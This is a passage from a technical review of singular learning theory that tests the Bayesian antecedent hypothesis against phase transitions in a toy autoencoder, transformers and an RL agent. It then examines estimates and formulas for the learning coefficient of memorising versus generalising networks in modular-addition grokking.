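Chen and colleagues also trained the six-feature autoencoder with SGD on a fixed set of 1,000 samples, and the same polygons appeared as plateaus in the loss. Up to the pentagon, training passes through them in the order they overtake one another in the posterior. The two orders differ after the pentagon, which is also where exact values of λ are available.

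### Two sets of runs

In one set of 30 runs, each with a different random seed, training started at a 4-gon with a little random noise (standard deviation 0.01) on every parameter. Each run lasted 4,500 epochs, or 225,000 steps, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. Chen and colleagues chose this start so that a run would soon reach solutions with a high loss and could still move to several better ones. Their appendix shows all seven runs that had a transition, and the main text shows one more example, which may be one of the 30. So at least 22 of the 30 runs never moved from one known solution to another.

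The other set had 400 runs of 5,000 epochs, also with 1,000 training samples. These runs started from parameters drawn from the posterior at n = 100, which is still broad, so the starting points were scattered. The loss curves nevertheless flatten out at the losses of the catalogued polygons.

Together, the two sets produced eight different transitions. A plus marks an ignored feature with a constant output, and a minus marks a silenced corner. The λ values of the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon are exact, and the rest come from the estimator. The last column gives the solution to the switch equation, using these λ values and the prior terms that Chen and colleagues tabulate.

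| Transition | Loss | λ | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 | 23 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 | 94 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 | 14 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 | 82 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 | 222 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 | 190 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7 | 237 |
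| 5 → 5⁺ | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7 → 8.5 | 1,590 |

Some runs made several of these moves in a row. The run shown in the main text goes from 4⁺⁺⁻ to 4⁺ to the pentagon. At each step the loss drops sharply and the estimated λ jumps, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

The labels show a pattern that can be explained without Bayesian theory. Each of the six features is either stored, given a constant output, or dead, meaning its output is zero for every input. In each of the first seven rows, the network stores one more feature and has one fewer constant output, while the number of dead features stays the same. This is likely because a dead output has no gradient, so training cannot revive it, whereas an output that is always on still has a gradient and can grow a column of its own. This would also explain why the runs stop at 4⁻, 4⁻⁻, 4 and 5, which have no constant outputs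 left to convert.

The move from 5 to 5⁺ is the exception, because a dead feature gains a constant output. When a pentagon's sixth output is off for every input, the gradient for the sixth column and bias is exactly zero on every minibatch. A run can therefore make this move only from the edge of the pentagon's flat region, where the sixth output is still on for some inputs. None of the runs that Chen and colleagues plot individually contains this move, so it presumably comes from the set of 400 runs.

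### What the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis rules out

Under the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, if training moves from solution α to solution β, then β should overtake α in the posterior at some sample size. Neither solution has to be the most probable overall, and that sample size may be far from the one used in training.

To see what this excludes, ignore the constants. The switch equation then becomes

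n / log n = −Δλ / ΔL.

The left side is positive for every n above 1. Training lowers the loss, so ΔL is negative, and the equation can hold only if Δλ is positive. If both the loss and λ fell in a training transition, β would have the lower free energy at every sample size, so the transition would have no antecedent.

A further restriction applies to runs with several transitions. Suppose a run goes from α to β to γ, and the corresponding Bayesian transitions occur in the same order as n grows. Since n / log n increases with n (above n = 3), −Δλ/ΔL must be larger for the later transition, so each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit increase in λ than the one before it. On a plot of loss against λ, the path starts steep and flattens out. This restriction assumes that the transitions occur in the same order in training time as in sample size, which the hypothesis itself does not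 state.

By the estimates, all eight transitions satisfy the rule about λ. The slopes are also in the right order. In the run that starts at 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻, the loss falls by 0.25 per unit of λ in the first transition and by 0.05 in the second. From 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ the figures are 0.061 and 0.026. In the longest sequence they are 0.0292, 0.0286 and 0.0046, and the first two are so close that a small error in λ would reverse their order.

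### Could the hypothesis have failed?

Gradient descent lowers the loss whether or not the posterior influences training, so the stepwise drops in loss are not evidence for the hypothesis. Only the rise in λ tests it, and the strength of that test depends on how often λ would rise as the loss falls even if the hypothesis were false.

In this model, the solution with the lower loss nearly always has the higher λ. According to the published losses and estimates, this holds for 151 of the 153 pairs formed from the catalogue's 18 families of solutions. The exceptions are the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon, which tie exactly according to the algebra, and 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ and 4⁻⁻, whose estimates differ by 0.2. Almost any rule for moving between catalogued solutions to lower loss would therefore have produced opposing staircases, with loss stepping down as λ steps up. This regularity is an interesting fact about the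 loss function, and SLT gives a reason to look for it, but it means that seeing the staircases in training runs confirms very little.

The λ estimates are also doubtful because Chen and colleagues chose the sampler's step size by hand for each group of solutions with similar loss, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the worst 4-gons to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the pentagon and hexagon. Steps that are too small make the estimate too low, so part of the rise in λ could come from the rise in step size. The six transitions between 4-gons are consistent with this. In four of them, λ rises by 0.8 to 1.9 and the step size is two or five times larger for the later solution. In the other two (4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻), the step size is the same for both solutions and λ rises by only 0.20 and 0.07.

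Counting directions suggests that the small rises are closer to the truth. With four features, silencing one corner of the square lowers the possible range of λ from 4–5.5 to 3–4.5. With five features, adding a constant output raises the range by 1. If both shifts carry over to six features, reviving a corner and giving up a constant output would leave λ about the same, though nobody has derived the exact values. The evidence for a rise from the 4⁺-gon to the pentagon is stronger, since the five-feature counts give a λ of at most 6.5 for the 4⁺-gon and 7 for the pentagon. The rise of 1.5 from 5 to 5⁺ is exact.

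Chen and colleagues call two of the eight cases inconclusive, the same two whose estimates barely change. The standard deviations of the λ values are between 0.76 and 1.0, so even the sign of Δλ is uncertain. In the case of 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻, even a true rise of 0.07 would be too small for the two free energies to cross without the prior term. They would cross only where n / log n equals −Δλ/ΔL, which is 1.4, but n / log n never falls below about 2.72. With the prior term they cross at n ≈ 14, where the formula is not very reliable because it is meant for large n. For the other six transitions, Chen and colleagues judge that an antecedent probably exists, based on plots of the free energy with a band of one standard deviation around each estimate.

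### Negative complexity

Some of the λ estimates along the training runs are negative, although λ by definition cannot be. Chen and colleagues traced this to the sampler, which can move into a region with a lower loss when its steps are too large. The estimator multiplies the difference in loss by n / log n, about 145 for 1,000 samples. A move from the 4⁺⁻⁻-gon (loss 0.215) to the plain square (0.111) therefore lowers the estimate by about 15, more than any true λ in the catalogue.

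A smaller step size fixes the problem but requires a longer run. For the values in the table, Chen and colleagues ran ten chains per solution and discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. They could not do this during training because they did not know in advance which solution the run would visit next, so they kept one setting throughout. They argue that the ranking is still correct even where the numbers are inaccurate.

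The ranking may be correct because of a sampling artifact. When the sampler starts at a higher loss, it has more room to move to lower loss, which makes the estimate more negative. When a run drops to a better plateau, the estimate rises simply because there is less room to fall. So in the highly degenerate 4-gons, some of the stepwise rise in the estimate probably just reflects the stepwise fall in the loss. A better plot would show λ re-estimated at each plateau after the run, with settings suited to that solution.

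### Why training time is not sample size

Within each run, the transitions in the first seven rows of the table occur in order of their critical sample sizes (23 before 94, 82 before 222, 190 before 237). But the dataset had 1,000 samples throughout training, more than any of these critical sizes, so the staircases do not show the posterior changing as samples are added. The runs passed through solutions that the posterior at n = 1,000 no longer favored.

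From the pentagon onwards, the order differs as well. If training time played the role of sample size, a run at the pentagon should next move to the hexagon, which has the lower free energy above about 600 samples. Chen and colleagues never saw this move in training. They suggest that a barrier may separate the two regions, or that the move may be too unlikely per step to show up. A more specific reason is that the sixth feature receives no gradient inside the pentagon's flat region, so nothing pushes its column outwards. If the run reaches the 5⁺-gon instead, the loss rises in all 17 directions other than rotation, so the network would have to increase its loss to leave. The free-energy formula includes neither obstacle.

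Instead, some runs went from 5 to 5⁺. The values for this pair are ΔL = −0.00694, Δλ = 1.5 and Δc = 0.003, and the switch equation is

−0.00694 n + 1.5 log n + 0.003 = 0,

which gives n ≈ 1,590. At 1,000 samples the equation still favours the pentagon by about 30 to one. The training run thus made a move for which, on this calculation, the data were not yet sufficient, and it skipped the move that the data did support. If the likelihood's factor of ½ applies to the loss, the crossing moves out to about 3,530 and the mismatch grows.

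However, the published constants used in this calculation count only the prior density at each solution, which is almost identical for these two. They leave out the size of the pentagon's flat region, which is worth about 3.5. That could be enough to bring the crossing down to n = 1,000, which would take a further difference of 3.4 in favour of the 5⁺-gon. The sampled posterior is therefore better evidence. In the one run that Chen and colleagues inspected at n = 1,000, the pentagon was still ahead of the 5⁺-gon, though the counts are small.

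These results count against the idea that training moves through the same sequence of solutions as the posterior does when the sample size grows. The hexagon's absence from training is the clearer evidence, since both the formula and the sampler favour it at 1,000 samples. The results don't refute the weaker Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which requires only that the 5⁺-gon overtake the pentagon at some sample size.

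### The argument about larger networks

People disagreed from the start about whether such transitions exist outside toy models. When Timaeus, a research organisation that applies SLT to neural networks, presented its programme, it said the strongest criticism was that nobody knew how common phase transitions are in training. A sceptical reader thought even this criticism conceded too much. The reader agreed that larger networks have S-shaped loss curves, but argued that these can arise without a phase transition in the physicist's sense, which requires a change in which state minimises some energy. If a task needs several parts of a network to work together, each part has only a weak gradient until the others are in place, so the loss stays flat and then drops. The reader suspected that this was how induction heads form, the components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence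 of the current word and copy what followed it.

Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the autoencoder paper, replied that the term covers two things. A Bayesian transition in the sample size is a first-order phase transition in the sense of statistical physics, once the posterior is treated as a Boltzmann distribution. A training transition is a concept from dynamical systems theory. It occurs when a run is influenced first by one critical point and then by another, and in a large network there may be no visible plateau between them. Murfet agreed that the link between the two is not obvious. But he argued that, for large enough n, the only real obstacle to a training transition having a Bayesian antecedent is that λ might not rise, and that λ can be estimated even in networks for which nothing can be proved. He conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy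 size, but he was reasonably confident that they exist.

The reader accepted that the S-curves from cooperating parts are training transitions in the toy cases, and guessed that their Bayesian counterparts would be easy to prove there. Murfet agreed. The reader also wished that people would say whether by "transition" they mean an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise. The two still disagreed, mostly about how much it matters that a training transition has a Bayesian counterpart. Murfet's criterion is easy to meet, because a lower loss and a higher λ guarantee a crossing at some sample size if the constants are modest, though that size may be larger than any dataset that will ever exist. Meeting it does not show that the posterior has anything to do with why the network changed when it did, since cooperating parts could produce exactly the same curve and the same rise in λ.

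### Later measurements

However, the criterion has sometimes failed in transformers. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and a smaller transformer, with about 50,000, that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They divided each run into five stages, with boundaries where the λ curve levels off.

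The loss fell in all ten stages, and the estimated λ rose in seven. It fell in the other three, by 1.57 in the language model's third stage and by 12.3 and 44.1 in the regression model's third and fourth. When the loss and λ both fall, the new solution is better and simpler than the old one, so the transition has no Bayesian antecedent unless the constant terms in the free energy create one. In the language model, the heads that attend to the previous word formed during the third stage, when λ fell slightly, and the induction heads discussed earlier formed during the fourth, when λ rose by 8.6.

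The slope rule also fails in the language model. The loss fell by 0.046 per unit of λ in the fourth stage and by 0.19 in the fifth, so the path became steeper. Neither failure is decisive, because these stages are stretches of training between plateaus in a noisy curve, and Hoogland and colleagues don't identify a solution at each end, whereas Chen and colleagues could. In the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues suspect that part of the fall in λ comes from weights in the normalisation layers collapsing to zero, which makes the output insensitive to many other parameters. They note that a lower λ at constant loss also lowers the free energy, and they call a full account of these stages an open problem. Grokking would be another example of λ falling at constant loss if the generalising solution has the lower λ.

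The most recent test extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the free-energy formula that replaces the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. They then trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid of open cells. The cheese was always in the top-left corner in some episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

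The agent typically went through three phases. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average estimated λ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and the regret dropped at each transition. The standard deviations (6, 47 and 85) are smaller than the gaps between these averages. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these runs to maximise the share with two transitions. With other settings, the agent could skip the second phase.

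The hypothesis predicts this result, which is more convincing because Elliott and colleagues derived the direction of the change before they ran the experiment. Like the autoencoder runs, however, the experiment tested only the sign of the change in λ, because they did not sample the posterior or calculate a critical sample size. Within the last phase, λ also drifted down in every run while the behaviour stayed almost the same. They attribute this to SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

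To connect training with the posterior, they use the number of episodes the agent has seen so far as the sample size. This is more natural here than in the autoencoder, because the agent gathers new episodes at every step. But they state that the relation between the posterior and the outcome of gradient training is not yet formally characterised. Lakkapragada (2025) tested a bolder claim, that free energy sets the rate at which transitions happen, on the superposition autoencoder and on a network that learns modular arithmetic.

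## Modular addition in 2023: the complexity of memorising and generalising networks

The memorising and generalising solutions fit the training data about equally well, so SLT can explain grokking only if the generalising one has the smaller λ. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob tested this at a hackathon in Melbourne on 7 and 8 October 2023. Their networks had between about 500 and 8,000 neurons, far too many for the algebra that worked on the six-feature autoencoder, so they compared estimates of λ with rough counts of how many weights must be set correctly for each solution. Cullen and colleagues cite the write-up, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, as an earlier result similar to theirs.

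### Counting the weights that matter

For the pentagon and the hexagon, Chen and colleagues took λ to be half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Panickssery and Vaintrob instead use d = 2λ, which they call the effective dimension. They write the probability that random weights have an excess loss below δ as roughly δ^(d/2). Loosely, d is the number of weights one would have to guess correctly to solve the task.

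A network that adds by rotation has few such weights. Panickssery and Vaintrob put the minimum at 4p and left the derivation to a later post, but a simple count gives the same number. For a single frequency, the embedding, which turns each input number into a list of values, has to hold a cosine and a sine for each of the p numbers, which makes 2p weights. The output layer needs a cosine and a sine for each of the p possible answers, which adds another 2p. The hidden layer in between has to multiply, and the number of weights this constrains does not depend on p. Extra neurons mostly add flat directions, so they should not change d.

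A random table allows no such saving, because knowing one answer does not help predict another. Each training example puts its own condition on the weights, so a network that has stored a fraction f of the table should have d of about fp². One effective dimension per example nearly matches the information needed to record the answers. Recording one arbitrary answer out of p takes log p units of information, and one effective dimension adds ½ log n to the free energy, which is log p − 0.11 for n = 0.8p².

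With 80% of the table as training data, the two counts are equal at p = 5. For larger p, the generalising solution is simpler, by a margin that grows with p. Neither count requires measuring λ on a trained network, but the generalising count of 4p depends on the rotation algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found by reverse-engineering trained networks.

### Estimates for networks that add

Panickssery and Vaintrob trained five networks for each of several primes from 23 to 53 and ran the estimator of Lau and colleagues on each. The average estimates were close to linear in p. The largest networks had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, but the estimates rose only slightly with network size. Above p = 50 the networks ended training with a worse loss, so Panickssery and Vaintrob could only conjecture that the linear trend continues.

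The slope was about 8, twice the minimum of 4. They were pleased, having expected to be off by more than a factor of ten. But the slope is harder to interpret than the line's straightness, because the theoretical count is d and the estimator returns λ, which is half of d. If the line shows the estimator's raw output, then d is 16p, four times the minimum.

They suggest that the factor of two arises because a network needs at least two rotation circuits, each with its own frequency, to do the task well. All their networks learned at least four. At p = 53, the number of circuits ranged from 4 to 7 between runs, but the estimates were within about 10% of each other. This result is a success for the estimator because simpler methods would not give it. Counting the directions in which the loss curves upwards gives zero if the circuits are interchangeable, since damaging one leaves the loss unchanged.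 If every circuit is necessary, the count grows in proportion to the number of circuits, so it is 75% higher for seven than for four.

Their explanation uses an idealised loss that is zero whenever at least k of the network's c circuits are exact. For c = 2 and k = 1, this loss is

L(w) = dist(w, C₁)² · dist(w, C₂)²,

where Cᵢ is the set of weights for which circuit i works, and dist is the distance to it. The minima are two crossing surfaces. As with the crossing lines of w₁²w₂², λ at the crossing is no larger than on either surface alone, so a spare circuit adds nothing.

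A slope of 8 needs k = 2, however, and then the explanation fits less well. If each circuit ties down 4p directions, the effective dimension where all c circuits are exact works out as

d = 4p · c / (c − k + 1).

With k = 2, this gives 8p for two circuits, 5.3p for four and 4.7p for seven. The value falls as c grows because a network with spare circuits can still work when all of them are slightly wrong. The values for four and seven circuits are close to each other, as in the measurements, but both are well below 8p. So the idealised loss accounts for either the weak dependence on the number of circuits or the slope, but not both.

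### Estimates for networks that memorise

For the memorising networks, Panickssery and Vaintrob used random commutative tables, in which a ∘ b always equals b ∘ a and the answers are otherwise arbitrary, with p from 5 to 40 in steps of 5. Up to p = 25, the estimates matched 0.8p², the number of training examples, apart from a constant offset, but above that the quadratic fit got worse. A network needs more parameters than some multiple of p² to store a random table. Their parameter counts grew only in proportion to p, so their networks were too small to store the larger tables. They believed bigger networks would restore the quadratic fit.

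At p = 25, the quadratic for memorising networks gives 500 and the line for generalising networks gives 200. The addition experiments used primes from 23 upwards, so they barely overlap with the range where the memorising estimates were considered reliable. On the larger tables, the estimates were still clearly higher for memorising networks than for generalising ones with the same architecture, so the ordering is better supported than the exact quadratic.

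The match with 0.8p² is also a little closer than expected. A commutative table of size 25 contains only 325 independent answers, and a random 80% of its cells would reveal about 308 of them, so a network that treats a and b alike would need to store only about 308 answers, not 500. Either the networks stored a ∘ b and b ∘ a separately, or the agreement is partly luck, which is more plausible given the uncertainty over λ and d.

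The estimator can also fail for memorising networks. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains that the estimator relies on the average of nLₙ exceeding its minimum by about λ log n at the prescribed noise level. Suppose a memorising network has one effective dimension per example, so that λ = 250 for 500 examples. Its loss should then rise by 250 × 6.2 / 500, or 3.1 per example. If the loss is cross-entropy, as is usual when the answer is one of a fixed list, uniform guessing among 25 answers scores log 25, or 3.2. The sampler has therefore lost nearly all the memorised answers and is no longer exploring the neighbourhood that λ describes. The estimate is much safer for a generalising network with p = 53 and d = 8p, whose loss should rise by about 0.7 against a guessing loss of 4.0.

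Vaintrob later made a broader version of this objection in a forum note, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. SLT's approximation becomes exact as n goes to infinity, but neural networks have so many dimensions that its errors can be very large at finite n. Memorising networks never approach that limit, because their λ grows in proportion to n.

### Estimates during training

Panickssery and Vaintrob also ran the estimator on copies of the addition networks saved at various points in training. Most of these copies are not at minima, so an ordinary sampler would move downhill to parameters with a loss below the starting value and return a negative estimate, as happened with the autoencoder.

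To fix this, they computed the gradient of the loss at the saved point and let the sampler move only perpendicular to it. For example, the gradient of the loss L = w₁ + w₂² at the origin points along w₁, so an unrestricted sampler slides towards negative w₁. With w₁ fixed, only w₂² remains, and the estimate is ½. The restriction removes only the slope at the saved point, so if the loss is w₁ − w₂², it still falls along w₂ and the estimate is negative again. They also adjusted the noise level and, unlike Chen and colleagues, did not filter out badly behaved sampling chains.

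The resulting λ curve followed the test loss, although the estimator used only training data. Panickssery and Vaintrob wrote that the measurements "notice" the transition from memorising to generalising. The test loss rose for the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but one reader of the same plot saw nothing in the λ curve over the first five to ten checkpoints to mark where generalisation began. The estimate did start to climb faster, but the falling training loss could explain that just as well.

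The objection is fair, and it was hard to answer with these networks because they generalised early in training, so the fall in training loss overlapped with the change of solution. A convincing demonstration needs a long period in which the training loss is already flat and the test loss is still high. Panickssery and Vaintrob described the estimates at unstable points as an ad hoc extension with no exact theoretical value behind it. The estimates looked similar across runs with the same settings, but they were sensitive to the choice of settings.

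A later rerun with a public software package for estimating λ again produced a curve that closely tracked the test loss. Someone then plotted the sum of the squared weights for almost the same training setup, found a curve that looked much the same, and concluded that the two quantities measure basically the same thing there. Because weight decay shrinks the weights directly, this agreement leaves room for an explanation of grokking that does not involve λ. However, the squared weights enter the free energy only through the prior, in the constant term, and they do not always move with λ. In the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues, λ falls late in training while the weights grow.

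### A memorising solution is not a minimum of the full loss

Lau and colleagues define λ at a local minimum of the population loss, which averages over everything the data source can produce. In modular addition, this means all p² questions. A generalising network is at or near such a minimum. A memorising network is not, because it gets most unseen questions wrong and small changes to its weights can improve those answers. The volume law does not describe a point where nearby weights give a lower loss. The networks trained on random tables have the same problem, since they never saw a fifth of the cells.

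Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their transformers. They apply the estimator throughout training, although λ is defined only at local minima, and report stable values when the sampler is pulled back toward w* strongly enough. Stable values are useful for comparing checkpoints, but they are not necessarily learning coefficients.

One way to avoid this problem is to sample data repeatedly from the training questions alone. The population loss is then the training loss, and a memorising network that fits the training questions is a proper minimum. Cullen and colleagues do this in their formula for memorising networks, which assumes data distributed uniformly over a finite dataset. The memorising and generalising solutions then both have a well-defined λ on the same loss, so we can use the free energy formula to compare them.

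This repair weakens the theory's account of generalisation. Another theorem of Watanabe's puts a Bayesian learner's expected error on new samples at about λ/n, which is the usual reason for expecting a small λ to go with good generalisation. But if the source produces only training questions, the "new samples" are the same questions drawn again, and the theorem does not apply to the rest of the table. SLT can still explain why the posterior prefers the rotation algorithm, but the algorithm's correctness on unseen questions is a fact about addition that SLT does not supply.

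Running the estimator on training data already changes the source in this way. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they use the data twice, once to find w* and once to measure how the loss rises around it, and they saw no harm from this in their experiments. This reuse matters more in modular addition, because the gap between training loss and population loss is what makes the network grok.

### Skalse's objection

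Six weeks after the hackathon, Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain generalisation, because its theorems hold for good and bad learners alike. A Bayesian learner will do well relative to its own prior, but this helps only if that prior matches real-world problems.

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* illustrates this with a learner that has 15 parameters and computes

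f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point (1, 1). A person would choose the constant. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest λ, and that the learner would therefore prefer it, the most complicated of the five.

The claim about λ is wrong. Suppose the true function is x⁴ and the inputs are spread over an interval. The loss near the solution behaves like (θ₁ − 1)² plus the squares of the other four products. Each square adds ½ to λ however many factors it has, so λ = 5/2. If the true function is the constant 1, the last product has to equal 1 and the others 0, and λ is again 5/2. The two cases differ in the multiplicity m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. It enters the free energy through a smaller term, −(m − 1) log log n. At n = 1,000 this term favours x⁴ by about 7.7 units, so Skalse was right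 that the learner prefers x⁴, but the reason is m, not λ. His general point still stands. Daniel Murfet agreed in his reply that one can set up a learner in which the simpler function has the higher λ.

Murfet also separated two questions that people tend to conflate. The first is how models with more parameters than data can generalise at all, which he thought SLT comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. He agreed that SLT gives no deep reason for this, though it reduces the problem to explaining why λ is low on such data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam objected to the post's statement that SLT abstracts away from how parameters map to functions. λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and that map, so an unusual map leads to unusual preferences.

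Vaintrob argued that predictions relative to a loss landscape are still predictions, and that experiments sometimes confirm them, as in his work with Panickssery. He added that explaining why networks that could generalise still sometimes memorise requires recognising how different gradient training is from Bayesian sampling. Skalse asked why, since the memorising solution has some posterior weight and should therefore turn up with some frequency.

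The 2023 counts show that Vaintrob was right that Bayesian sampling and network training differ. For p = 53 with 80% of the table as training data, n is 2,247. One dimension per example gives the memorising solution a λ of about 1,124, and the 8p line gives the generalising solution a λ of 212. Their free energies differ by about 7,000, so a draw from the posterior should give the memorising solution less than once in 10³⁰⁰⁰ times. Even if the approximation is badly off at this n, Bayesian sampling would practically never memorise, whereas networks that grok memorise before they generalise.

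Before any measurements, the theory predicted which solution is simpler. The counts of 4p and fp² come from the task and the architecture. The measurements matched the predicted linear growth and ordering, and roughly matched the quadratic growth. The factor of two in the slope was found and explained only afterwards. The prediction also required knowing the generalising algorithm in advance. For a task whose algorithm nobody has worked out, λ would come from the estimator, applied, as *Math for AI safety* puts it, near the solution that training actually reached. This would measure complexity rather than predict it, so Skalse's objection applies in full, though he granted that SLT might well give a good account of grokking.

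*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two notions of simplicity with an experiment that does not use λ. The experiment shuffles the names of the rows, columns and answers in the table for addition modulo 97. One shuffled table, written as a polynomial, has 9,118 terms and looks like noise to a person. The task is essentially unchanged for the network, which can shuffle the rows of its embedding and output weights to match. In all 30 runs on ten such tables, the network memorised and then generalised, with a median accuracy of 1.000 on unseen questions. The 24 control runs used irregular tables, which also use every answer once in each row and column. In these runs the networks fitted the training cells but scored below 0.0014 on the rest, worse than chance. The counting argument predicts both results, because shuffling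 the weights leaves λ unchanged and an irregular table has no small set of cosines to store.

Gu and colleagues also prove part of this. Their result covers addition and every other finite commutative group, and it concerns the networks that fit the observed cells with a fixed margin and the smallest possible weights. As the table grows, with a fixed share of it observed, even the worst of these networks becomes right on nearly all unseen cells. The proof relies on the size of the weights, which tracked the test loss just as well as λ did, and it covers the unseen cells, which the theorem about λ/n leaves out.

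## Modular addition in 2026: formulas for complexity before and after grokking

The 2023 counts rested on a rough argument about how many weights each solution has to get right. In *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (also titled *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) proved formulas for λ in a network almost identical to Gromov's, both early in training, when it has memorised, and at the end, when it generalises. They argue that training moves from a complex solution to a simpler one. But for the network size in their main example, p = 53 with 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas give the generalising solution about three times the λ of the memorising one.

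The network has K hidden neurons and no biases. Given inputs a and b, each neuron adds one weight for a and one for b, then squares the sum. Each of the p outputs is a weighted sum of the K squares. The target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. Training minimises the squared error after subtracting averages, so guessing a constant does not reduce the error.

### The late formula

Each neuron has 3p weights: p for the possible values of a, p for those of b, and p that lead to the outputs. As in Gromov's network, scaling a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing ones down to match changes nothing, so one direction per neuron is flat. If every other small change to the weights alters the network's function, the loss rises quadratically in 3p − 1 directions per neuron, and λ is half the total:

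λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives λ = 79 × 1,024 = 80,896. The network has 162,816 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 81,408. Under the formula, the network is very nearly regular, and its only redundancy is the 1,024 scaling symmetries.

To prove the formula, Cullen and colleagues write each output as a quadratic form, defined by a symmetric table of coefficients that multiply pairs of inputs. The weights affect the loss only through these tables. The proof assumes that every neuron has nonzero weights, that the neurons' contributions to the tables are linearly independent, and that small changes to different neurons never cancel each other. Cullen and colleagues call these conditions generic, meaning that they hold for almost all weights, and add that λ can only be lower where the conditions fail.

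An appendix to the revised paper adds an upper limit on λ. Each output's table has 106 × 107 / 2 = 5,671 distinct coefficients, so the 53 outputs have 300,563 in total. Once K(3p − 1) exceeds that total, at about K = 1,902, λ stays at half the total, about 150,282.

Even this ceiling is too high for modular addition. The tables contain coefficients for pairs such as "a = 3 and a = 5", which never affect an answer because each question has only one first number. With 53² = 2,809 questions and 53 outputs each, changing the weights can alter at most 148,877 output values. By the same count of directions as before, λ cannot exceed half of that, about 74,438. The value of 80,896 is above this limit, so either at least one of the conditions behind the late formula fails on this task at this width, or the formula counts directions that don't affect any output.

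### The early formula

For the early stage, Cullen and colleagues follow a 2025 analysis of grokking by Tian, in which the output layer fits the training data quickly while the first layer hardly moves from its random starting weights. They freeze the first layer entirely. Only the pK output weights can then change, and training becomes p separate linear regressions, one per output, which all use the K neuron values as predictors. The λ of a linear regression is half the number of linearly independent predictors. If r of the K neurons are independent, the whole network has

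λ = pr/2.

There cannot be more than K independent neurons, so λ is at most pK/2. The lower bound comes from the inputs. These span 2p − 1 dimensions, one fewer than the 2p input units, because exactly one unit is on in each half. Squaring cannot reduce that number, so r is at least 2p − 1 as long as the network has that many neurons. Hence

p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2.

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the early λ lies between about 2,783 and 27,136.

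The range is wide, but a short calculation shows that the true value is at the top. A neuron's value for the question (a, b) is

(w_a + u_b)² = w_a² + u_b² + 2w_a u_b,

where w_a and u_b are its weights for the two numbers. Sums of products of the form w_a u_b can reproduce any 53-by-53 table, so the neurons can explore all 2,809 dimensions. Random neurons are then linearly independent until there are 2,809 of them. All 1,024 are independent here, and the early λ is exactly 27,136.

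### The ranking comes out backwards

This table compares the formulas with the limits obtained by counting outputs. The training set is 40% of all questions (about 1,124), the fraction Cullen and colleagues normally use.

| Count, for p = 53 and K = 1,024 | λ |
|---|---|
| every weight, as in a regular model | 81,408 |
| late formula, all neurons active | 80,896 |
| ceiling from outputs on all 2,809 questions | 74,438 |
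| ceiling from outputs on 1,124 training questions | 29,786 |
| early formula, upper bound (and exact value) | 27,136 |
| early formula, lower bound | 2,783 |

If we take the two formulas at face value, the generalising solution's λ is 53,760 larger than the memorising solution's. With 1,124 samples, that would add about 378,000 to its free energy. A Bayesian learner would then keep the memorising solution, and grokking would move the network to a solution with lower posterior probability. The appendices do not resolve this, because they contain separate proofs of the frozen-layer and full-network formulas but no comparison of their values.

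### Do most neurons fall silent?

Cullen and colleagues do allow for a smaller late value. Their late formula for a generalising solution replaces K with the effective width, K_eff, which is the number of neurons whose output weights are not all zero. Each active neuron adds 79 to λ. For λ to fall below the lower bound of 2,783, at most 35 of the 1,024 neurons could be active. For it to fall below the exact early value of 27,136, at most 343 could be active, or about a third. In general, the active fraction must be below p/(3p − 1).

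Gromov's exact solution seems to count against this. Every neuron in it has nonzero output weights, so K_eff equals K by the definition above. Extra width adds redundancy by repeating each frequency more times with different random phases, which cancels the unwanted waves better.

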